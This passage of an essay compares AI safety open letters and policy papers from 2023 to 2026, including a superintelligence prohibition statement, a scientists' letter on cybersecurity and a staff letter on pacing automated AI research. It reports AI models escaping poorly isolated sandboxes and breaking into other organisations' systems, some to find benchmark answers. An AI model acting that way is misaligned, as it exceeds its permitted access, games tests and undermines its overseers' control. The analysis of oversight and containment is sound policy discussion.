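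| Anderljung and colleagues | Make developers register and report frontier models, perhaps those above 10^26 operations | Governments | Draft a reporting rule and ask for comments on it |
| Bengio and colleagues | Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use | Major tech companies and public funders | Apply the share to a public research budget |

An official who wanted to act on the pause letter would first have had to decide which systems it covered, how to check that training had stopped and what legal power to use. Answering these questions would have taken much of the six months. The pause would also have been politically difficult, since it would have stopped work at named companies before anyone had shown that their next product was dangerous.

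The reporting rule could start small. The official would need to set a reporting threshold, a form and a deadline, and the paper suggests a possible threshold and notes its drawbacks. A US executive order of October 2023 used the same one. Companies could continue the training runs they report, so they would have less reason to fight the rule. The rule would also give a later regulator the information needed to judge whether anything stricter, such as a pause, is necessary.

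The one-third share is easy for a public funder to apply. A research council with £300 million for AI could reserve £100 million for safety in its next budget, provided it first defined what counted as safety. The share is much harder to apply to companies, because developers don't generally publish audited figures for safety spending. If an official asked for figures, each firm would use its own definition of safety.

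The papers also had the advantage of explaining their proposals, whereas the pause letter had given similar measures only a phrase each.

### Who agreed with whom

Several people presented the October paper as a consensus. CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, called it a "consensus paper" in its announcement, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). Stuart Russell, who founded the centre and co-wrote the paper, used the same words in the Oxford press release. He also complained that sandwich shops faced more rules than AI companies.

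Every co-authored paper is a consensus among its authors, because anyone who disagrees strongly can decline to join. Readers may take "consensus" to mean that the whole field agrees, which the authors denied. Their abstract, which RAND reproduces as *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), refers to "a lack of consensus about how to manage" extreme risks. Yann LeCun was not an author, and neither were the researchers who had attacked the pause letter. The organisers did not say whom they had asked or who had refused. The names therefore show that some very eminent people agree with the text, but not what share of experts do.

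The selection was still unusually wide in some ways, with authors from China as well as the West. They included Andrew Yao, China's first winner of the Turing Award, and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. Chinese participation matters because the proposal would need Beijing and Washington to cooperate. One co-author, commenting on a forum, was pleased that nobody from industry had taken part. Nobody from the leading AI laboratories had, but Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Hadfield had advised OpenAI until that year.

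The October version has no endorsement disclaimer, so a reader may assume that each author endorsed all of it. Comments by two of them in the Oxford press release suggest different priorities. Philip Torr of Oxford said that one of the biggest immediate risks was a government or industry using AI to control society, perhaps in a totalitarian state. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia warned about AIs that might outsmart people and resist being turned off. Torr's worry is somewhat at odds with the paper's proposal to give governments the power to license AI development and monitor supercomputers. Howard raised a similar objection.

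The authors may not all have approved the final wording either. Kahneman, a co-author of the article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, died in March 2024, before the journal version appeared. On a forum page about the article, another author wrote that keeping his name was probably the standard choice. As far as this author remembered, the others had not separately approved the last edits either. The edits may have been tiny, but the medical journals' rule would have required everyone's approval.

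Names can also affect how people read an argument. The person who posted the extracts praised the "respectable cast of authors", but added that this should affect only how policymakers saw the claims, not how anyone judged them. Some journalists treated the authors as signatories. Reuters called the paper a letter in *Top researchers* (2023) and a paper in another version of the same report, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023). Verdict (2023) described an open letter "signed by 24 AI academics" and wrote that businesses should spend a third of their total research budgets on AI safety. The authors had asked for a third of AI research budgets, which would be a far smaller sum for a carmaker or a drug company.

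A larger process can reduce the problem of selection without removing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was meant to summarise what AI researchers across the world agree on, and it mainly covers research priorities. People agree more easily on what to study than on whom to license, so this kind of document, like the one-sentence statement, can include more people because they have to agree to less.

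### How the claims have fared by 2026

Both papers made claims about the cost of AI models that later readers could check. Anderljung and colleagues assumed that the best models would remain very expensive to build. This mattered because a regulator can supervise a handful of companies but not millions of people. In 2025, a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, put the cost at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten firms in the United States. The assumption had therefore held for at least two years, and the cost had risen at least tenfold. Bengio and colleagues were also right to expect companies to spend much more on training.

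The threshold of 10^26 operations has held up less well. In November 2023 the software developer François Chollet compared limits on computation to limits on the size of databases and predicted that they wouldn't "age well". He was criticising such limits in general, and a reporting threshold is much milder than a cap. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, although by most estimates its training had used far less than 10^26 operations. The paper had described this weakness and suggested lowering the threshold automatically as methods improved.

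They had also written that it would be prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous. This was too vague to be proved wrong, because "next generation" has no date. But in mid-2026 the US government restricted or delayed Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over fears about cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Three years after the paper, an administration that publicly opposed regulation had begun to treat frontier models roughly as the paper recommended, though apparently without the standards or licensing system that would have made its decisions predictable.

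The most important claims in the October paper are harder to test. "This decade or the next" runs to the end of 2039, so the forecast about AI outperforming people can't be proved wrong before 2040. The 2026 evidence on loss of control is disputed. According to that year's International AI Safety Report, existing systems could not cause it, but David Krueger, a co-author of the October paper, published an article titled *Rogue AI is already here*. If-then commitments did become common, but Krueger also accused Anthropic of abandoning one of its own. Companies can evidently make such promises without being bound by them, as Russell had warned when he asked for laws instead of voluntary codes.

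The claim about how much effort goes to safety is the easiest to check. According to the Oxford press release in 2024, an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were on safety, and the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million, compared with the FDA's $6.7 billion. Anyone can repeat these counts, but spending inside companies is harder to see. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI, and it broke up the team responsible in May 2024, the month the *Science* article appeared. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore document thought that critical research on managing AI risks was still undone. But they doubted that science was the main bottleneck, and if they are right, spending a third of the budget on safety would matter less than giving governments the powers both papers wanted them to have.

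## Letters from outside the AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The papers of 2023 gave officials proposals to work from, but campaigners and scientists kept writing letters. Two of these letters were meant to correct different faults in the 2023 appeals. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again demanded that companies stop some of their work, but it dropped the deadline and sought signatories from far outside science. In October 2026 several hundred scientists asked for specific precautions against a kind of accident that had already happened. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both letters.

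### A prohibition with two conditions

The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when two conditions are met. There would have to be "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and it would also need "strong public buy-in". In a preamble, the Future of Life Institute welcomed the health and prosperity that AI tools might bring, then listed dangers that people associate with superintelligence, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction. The institute wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

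In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the statement, which he signed, demands more than the 2023 sentence on extinction and less than that year's pause letter. He had declined to sign the pause letter but had been glad it existed. He now thought he had been wrong to be glad, because opponents had used the letter for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted to stop at GPT-4.

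The ban proposed in the 2025 text doesn't cover ordinary AI systems. Mowshowitz pointed out that its loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecast a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect anyone's work in that time. That argument was weaker a year later, when leading companies were openly using AI to help build newer AI systems.

The drafters did not say who would decide whether the conditions had been met. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean a survey of AI researchers, a report by an international panel or a vote of national academies, and these could give different answers. Many of the researchers best placed to judge also work for companies that would profit if the conditions were judged to be met. The consensus would have to be about a system nobody had built yet, and researchers who disagree about whether superintelligence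 is dangerous at all are unlikely to agree on when it is safe.

Public buy-in is no easier to define. A government could measure it with a poll, a referendum or a parliamentary vote, but superintelligence would also affect people outside the country that built it, and the text doesn't specify which countries' publics count.

Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same press release Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts "want to ban it". Russell's description fits the proposal's wording better, because the prohibition would end if its conditions were met. A new medicine is also forbidden until its maker shows that it is safe. But a drug company can take its evidence to an agency that has to decide, and no such agency exists for superintelligence. Until somebody sets one up,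 the prohibition would in practice be indefinite.

The organisers were also inconsistent about what they wanted to prohibit. The statement's preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "most" cognitive tasks (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but was poor at running a business might be superintelligent under the press release's definition but not under the statement's. In a law, the choice between these definitions could move the start of the ban by years.

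### The signatories and the poll

The pause letter and the statement on extinction had drawn signatures mainly from people in or near technology, and critics suspected some of them of promoting their own products. In 2025 the institute sought a different mix of signatories. They included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, signed too. So did Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am.

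This breadth had a political purpose. It is harder for politicians of either party to dismiss a view as peculiar to the other side when Bannon and Rice both hold it. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. It argued that worries about superintelligence had been easy for critics to dismiss because they lacked mainstream scientific and public support, and that opinion was now changing.

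Most of the famous signatures are weak evidence about the technology. Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", but he knows no more than other well-read people about whether anyone could control it. The count of five Nobel laureates seems to include Beatrice Fihn, who did not win a Nobel Prize herself but led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Peace Prize. Of the other four, only Hinton is an AI researcher. Daron Acemoğlu is an economist, and Frank Wilczek and John Mather are physicists.

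The objection is much weaker against the second condition, because an actor or a pastor is as entitled as a computer scientist to say whether the public has agreed to something. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, made a similar point when he complained that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether doing so was acceptable.

The signatories' comments again show a mix of motives. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, thought building superintelligent machines was immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates people, grooms children and serves advertisements. Systems far below superintelligence can do all of this, so the prohibition would not prevent it.

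The institute began with hundreds of prominent signatories and then opened the list to everyone. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 names within days, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000. The lower of the institute's two published totals was 71,390 in July 2026, which would mean that at least two-thirds of the names arrived in the first weeks.

The institute also released a poll of Americans. Only 5% supported the current course of unregulated development, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark claimed from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He had counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, which must include people who only wanted more rules or had no opinion. The 64% is the better figure for opposition, and it is still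 a large majority. The press release included no sample size or question wording, only a link to the full results, and the pollster's client was campaigning for one of the answers.

### Whether a ban needs a plan

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, thought the statement silly and counterproductive. He argued that an actual policy based on it "would not feel nice to sign". He thought governments could stop every country from building superintelligence only by creating a global organisation with almost unchecked power, which he considered worse than the problem. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

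The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can state a shared aim first and then work out the means. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not have to define "child" or "labour" before demanding a ban. Ball answered, correctly, that child labour laws are far easier to apply. An inspector can check a child's age on a birth certificate, but has no comparable way to tell whether a model halfway through training will outperform everyone at everything. The pause letter used an existing system, GPT-4, as its yardstick, and the 2023 paper on frontier regulation offered 10^26 operations of computation, but the 2025 statement gives regulators nothing they could measure in time.

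Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply asked that nobody ever build superintelligence. He objected to the requirement to prove safety first, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed. He had assumed the drafters included the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

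Kokotajlo called the statement common sense and agreed that it was not a detailed policy. That is a fair defence against the charge of vagueness, but the statement used the word "prohibition", which refers to a law with penalties, so critics had good reason to ask how it would work. Ball's own alternative was too stark, though. Governments have banned chemical weapons by treaty and send inspectors to check, and this has not given anyone unchecked power over the world. A treaty on superintelligence would be harder to verify, but it need not create the unchecked power Ball feared.

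### The scientists' letter on cybersecurity

During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In several cases the models had escaped from poorly isolated test environments (sandboxes). Scientists responded on 13 October with an open letter. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* referred only to "multiple organizations", and journalists identified the companies. The letter warned that without immediate changes such incidents would continue and do far more damage to critical infrastructure (Karadeglija, 2026, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*).

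The signatories made three requests, which dpa-AFX quoted almost in full:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment, and should begin by air gapping the models, which means disconnecting them from outside networks.
- Governments and experts in both AI and cybersecurity should help to establish an international body. It would set standards for safely giving such models more access, including to the internet, and would keep a record of containment failures.
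- Companies must report every security incident that involves a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make the reports public.

The signatories blamed both the models and the people running the tests. They asked for more alignment research to make models behave more predictably, but they also described some of the break-ins as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better sandboxes could have prevented, according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed, told his country's public broadcaster that isolating the test environment and granting the system fewer permissions would have stopped some of them. He compared the proposed register to aviation, where investigators study each accident so that the whole industry can learn. He added that countries can share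 reports without adopting the same regulations (Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026)).

Yann LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that the recent incidents are mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. The letter is closer to his view than the lack of his signature suggests, because its most urgent request is for an engineering fix that people can support without having any opinion about extinction.

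The scientists wanted developers to restrain their own models. The companies' earlier request, in OpenAI's August 2026 open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, was about protecting hospitals, water plants and other services from increasingly capable attackers. The scientists also said voluntary commitments were not enough, weeks after six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

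The signatories came from 34 countries at the launch. TecnoAndroid counted 415 soon after publication, nearly all university academics. The number had reached 499 by 19 October, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Besides famous AI researchers, they included security specialists such as Ron Rivest of MIT, who co-invented the RSA encryption method, and Carmela Troncoso of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. Some had ties to government. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis lead the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote both 2023 papers, had just joined the Canadian prime minister's advisory council on AI.

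### How far the letter resembles a short paper

Much like a short policy paper, the scientists' letter describes a problem, gives two causes and recommends remedies for both. It is more specific than the pause letter, and an official can tell who is supposed to do what.

The letter doesn't work out the details. Its requests apply to "cyber-capable" models, but almost any model that writes software can find some flaws in it, so a company needs to know how capable a model must be before the requests apply. The 2023 paper on frontier regulation discussed a similar question in an appendix without settling it. Air gapping is also harder to apply to a product than to a model in a laboratory. A company can't disconnect a model that customers reach over the internet, although it can prevent the model from opening connections of its own. Many customers pay for those connections because they want an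 assistant that can search the web or repair software on a remote server. A paper would have had to estimate what would be lost without them and say which uses justify that loss.

The letter also gives few details about the proposed body. Infobae noted that it does not settle who would run the body, who would pay for it or how anyone would force companies to report. These gaps matter because the air gap is supposed to be temporary. Companies would give models more access as the body's standards showed them how to do it safely, and if governments never created the body, those standards would not exist. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also calls for a restriction that lasts until a condition is met, but the scientists proposed a body to judge the condition, and their restriction would be much less burdensome.

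Responsibility for the text also works differently than in a paper. The alphabetical list of signatories doesn't show who wrote it. New people could sign after publication, and the 499th signatory had no chance to correct the air-gapping request. Despite its detail, then, the text is still a letter. That was probably the right choice, because isolating a test environment is ordinary good practice that needs little argument, and writing a paper would have meant a year without the precaution. The international body, though, needs its own paper.

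### A statement aimed at investors

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released the MisAnthropic Statement, a short statement against the company. The National reported at least 80 signatories at first, and the center's *AISN #86* later gave more than 1,000. They declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI that it had itself called dangerous, while weakening its safety promises and lobbying for rules that suited it. The signatories included supporters of a slowdown, such as Tegmark, people who want AI to advance faster, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival company xAI. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the text makes no concrete request to investors, though Tegmark personally urged them to think twice. Anthropic had dropped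 its promise to pause alone, a decision David Krueger had also attacked, on the grounds that developers with weaker protections would otherwise set the pace. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert declined to sign because he found the wording too strong. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that some organisations agreed in private but feared for their relationships or funding. The share offering still raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, but this is weak evidence of whether investors found the charge convincing, because buyers in a large offering have usually placed their orders before the last day.

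### What a long list and a short one are good for

The 71,390 names on the *Statement on Superintelligence* are a poor measure of public opinion. If the institute's poll is right, about 170 million American adults agree with something close to the statement, and the signatories are a tiny, self-selected part of them. The poll is better evidence of how many people hold the view, whatever its faults. The first few dozen names are the most informative part of the list, because they show that people with opposed politics and reputations to protect were willing to take the same position in public. A politician can see from these names that the position is safe to hold, which is much harder to tell from a percentage. The tens of thousands of later signatures are useful for publicity and for building a mailing list.

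The value of an expert list depends on whether the experts know the subject of the request. Rivest and Troncoso have more authority on isolating a computer system than Hinton, though Hinton's name made the headlines. Signatures from twenty experienced security specialists would have supported the request for air gapping almost as well as those of 499 scientists. More names mainly make it harder to dismiss the view as that of one laboratory or country. Most of the signatories have no special authority on the international body, which is a question of law and diplomacy.

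Neither list can show that the "broad scientific consensus" in the 2025 statement exists, because both leave out researchers who disagree. A survey of a random sample of experts that also reported how many refused to answer would be much better evidence.

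## A staff letter and a 22-author paper on the same question in 2026

The October letter on cybersecurity came mainly from university scientists, who had watched the break-ins from outside the companies. Company staff had published their own letter in July, warning governments about AI systems taking over the work of AI research. In September, 22 authors, at least three of whom had signed the staff letter, published a paper for governments on the same danger. Since the subject, the year and some of the people are the same, most of the differences between the two texts come from the format.

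### What the staff asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, takes about a minute to read. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They said that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but that capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Their only request was for the US government to back an international project to build "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of the most advanced automated AI development.

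The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Asking for tools first makes sense because a company that slows down alone loses ground and can't tell whether rivals who promise to slow down are doing so. The 2023 pause letter, by contrast, called on labs to stop before anyone could check that they had. Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed to existing work on checking by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which shows that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information. An inspector could then rerun part of a computation to see whether a company had described it truthfully.

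The request also suited people who disagreed about when and how much to slow down. Daniel Eth, who later co-wrote the September paper, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. He said pacing meant not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least not without a way to turn it off (quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Dean Ball wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought governments might urgently want an indefinite ban. Both Ball and Carroll signed, and the same tools could be used for a temporary slowdown or an indefinite ban.

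Ball signed the staff letter nine months after attacking the *Statement on Superintelligence* for demanding a ban without a workable plan. By July he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. The staff letter had no plan either, but it asked a government to help make one, and Ball said that failing to do so would be negligent.

### Reasons in the comments

The letter contains no evidence, but some signatories supplied it in comments on the website. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that AI agents can now find and exploit real software flaws. She added that the ability to respond to a crisis can't be reliably built during one, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, while taking the ExploitGym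 test, had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers.

Others gave different reasons in their comments. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, wanted time to study how many people and AI systems affect one another, which he thought nobody could do in a hurry. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI pointed out that companies and countries have an interest in going as fast as possible, even if a future that did "not arrive all at once" would be better for humanity.

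Some comments expressed reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned response was better than a panicked one (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

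The letter mentions only emerging risks, security measures and oversight. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, speaking for himself, went much further. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, though he called the number very approximate. He also listed what he would do with extra time, such as learning to understand the inner workings of models, training outside auditors on real cases and preparing for biological attacks.

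An official who reads the comments gets a better argument than one who reads only the letter, but each comment commits only its writer.

### How many signed, and what share of the staff

The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026), 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day, and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), a rise of 17% in five days. The 2023 pause letter started with about the same number and gained tens of thousands. This one grew less because only staff of AI companies could sign it, and the organisers, who included two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had collected most of the names before publication.

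Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen companies. Mowshowitz found only one conspicuous absence, Elon Musk's xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX.

Since only company staff could sign, it is possible to estimate what share of them did. Andrew Trask searched the website for company names on the evening of 28 July and divided the results by the number of employees on LinkedIn that day. Mowshowitz published his figures:

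| Company | Employees on LinkedIn, 28 July 2026 | Signatories found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

These numbers are rough. LinkedIn counts anyone who lists the company as an employer. The Google figure may include signatories who work at Google but outside DeepMind, which would make the share too high. A text search can also count a person twice, because the site prints the employer both in the list of names and beside each comment. That error can't be large, because even if all 76 comments had come from Anthropic staff, the company's share would fall only to 8.4%.

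So at least nine out of ten Anthropic employees had not signed on the first day. Some may have been missing because they were never invited or did not want their names on a public list, rather than because they disagreed. The headcounts also include salespeople, lawyers and accountants, whom the organisers had less reason to approach. If a third of Anthropic's employees do technical work, and nearly all the signatures came from them, the share among technical staff would be almost 30%. Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4% of the best-known people at these companies had signed.

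The difference in signatures between companies is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, since many joined because of its focus on safety. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also signed, so a junior employee risked little by doing the same. Google's management had not taken a side. A signature from a Google employee may therefore be better evidence of conviction than one from an Anthropic employee, although fewer people at Google signed.

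The letter had hundreds of signatories at each of two companies, including several of their most senior scientists, so it was not the work of a handful of dissidents. But the great majority of staff at the AI companies have not said what they want, so one cannot fairly say that the staff as a whole want a way to slow down.

### The companies' endorsements and the rival letter

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research, published in June, pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. It also spoke of working with the open-source community, which the letter does not mention. Neither company promised to do anything by a certain date.

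Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely". Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the letter, but on the same day chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was full of doom and said tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The letter therefore reflected official policy at two companies and the signatories' personal views at the others.

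Four days earlier, companies had published a very different letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Microsoft initiated it, and 235 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. They wanted to dissuade the US government from restricting open-weight models. They argued that closed models can be stolen or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They said open weights let many people look for flaws and fix them. They also defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another.

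Anthropic, which had not signed, replied that it had never advocated banning open-weight models. But it wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks.

OpenAI signed the open-weights letter late and then endorsed the staff letter. The first concerns who may use a finished model and the second how fast companies build the next one, so the two positions don't contradict each other, but open weights make a slowdown harder to enforce. If governments agreed to slow the most advanced developers for a year, and the weights of only slightly less capable models were already public, anyone with enough chips could keep improving those models, and inspectors would have to watch many more places. Neither letter mentions this problem, though a paper on either subject would have had to address it.

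A company's signature on the open-weights letter shows that its management approved the text, but not whether other employees agree. The staff letter shows the opinions of individuals, and readers had to wait for the companies' statements to learn management's position.

### Objections to the letter

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. This is a good objection to the United States slowing down alone, but the signatories did not ask for that. Ball answered such doubts by saying that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since it would influence many other countries. Samuel Hammond, another co-author of the September paper, would address China only after American companies had solved the problem among themselves. He suggested an industry agreement under the Defense Production Act, with a narrow antitrust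 exemption so that the companies could coordinate delays. Neither Ball nor Hammond explained how to persuade the Chinese government.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained more bluntly that the people who signed run these companies and "could just stop." The usual answer is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation this way.

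The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejected that answer. He thought the danger was already so great that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a leading lab, whatever the others did, and that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for the next to stop. Mowshowitz did not yet agree but said he had become much less sure over the previous two weeks. Later events partly support Sinofsky. In August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced development after the attack on Hugging Face (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)), so a company can temporarily stop part of its work without a treaty. But OpenAI paused after an accident of its own, and competitors that had not had one had less reason to follow.

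Other critics saw an attempt by large companies to keep smaller ones out. Whether they are right depends on which tools governments build, and the letter is too vague to settle that. A fixed speed limit for everyone would preserve the current leaders' advantage, but it would also help the leader's closest rivals by preventing it from using automated research to pull far ahead. A licence that only large firms could afford would be much easier to criticise, but the signatories didn't ask for one.

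Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the text from the other side. In a clause-by-clause review, he called it progress but said it still played down the danger. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he wrote, somebody would close it at once, and the engineers would not begin a joint statement by promising better commutes. He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it assumes AI is basically good. He also thought security measures would be useless against machines that can improve themselves. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

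Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better and that the signatories ought to have been able to write it. But he thought that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, and that listing security measures did not imply they were sufficient. He is probably right about the signatures, but Soares's objection still holds, because the drafters left it unclear, probably on purpose, whether a signatory fears more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face or the end of humanity.

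Tim Fist pointed out that the letter doesn't specify any intervention or give evidence that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz thought trying to do so would have been a serious mistake. Two months later, the paper specified interventions and gave evidence of that kind.

### How AI research could speed itself up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the paper on 28 September 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues submitted it to arXiv two days later and posted a revised version there in late October.

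Their starting point is that AI already does much of the work of AI research and development. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, and OpenAI reported that its systems routinely did tasks that would take its staff days (GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*). If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every three months or so, by mid-2028 systems will be able to complete tasks that take experts several months.

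Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, but once a system can do the job as well as an expert, a company can run many copies of it. The authors estimated how many by dividing the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) OpenAI can generate in a day, about 10^13, by the number models used on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, about 500,000. The result is 20 million researchers working a full day. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they gave a range of two million to 200 million. They also assumed that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which may be optimistic.

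These automated researchers would improve the software that runs them. Better software lets a company run more copies or train a more capable model on the same chips, and the larger or better workforce improves the software again. But ideas also get harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

The authors modelled this with an equation that economists use for innovation:

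dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour adds, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. With full automation, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster.

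The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or r. In the long run, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 1.4, doubling the number of researchers makes the software about 2.6 times as good. The company can then run 2.6 times as many researchers, which is more than the doubling that produced the improvement, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the one before.

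Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI research, with central values of about 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues centred their argument on these values but also reported the ranges that, according to the model, have a 90% probability of containing the true value: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third range excludes values below 1, so on this evidence acceleration is more likely than not but far from established.

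### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

To show how fast progress might accelerate, the authors averaged the estimates for the three areas, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With a difference of 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

They based the length of the first doubling on recent estimates that better software alone halves the computation needed to train a given model every 4.5 months. The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth only about two weeks. The growth rate passes ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up to nine. The nine doublings take 17 months in total. After that, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

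Without any acceleration, software would improve about 14-fold in those 17 months. With it, nine doublings make software 512 times as good.

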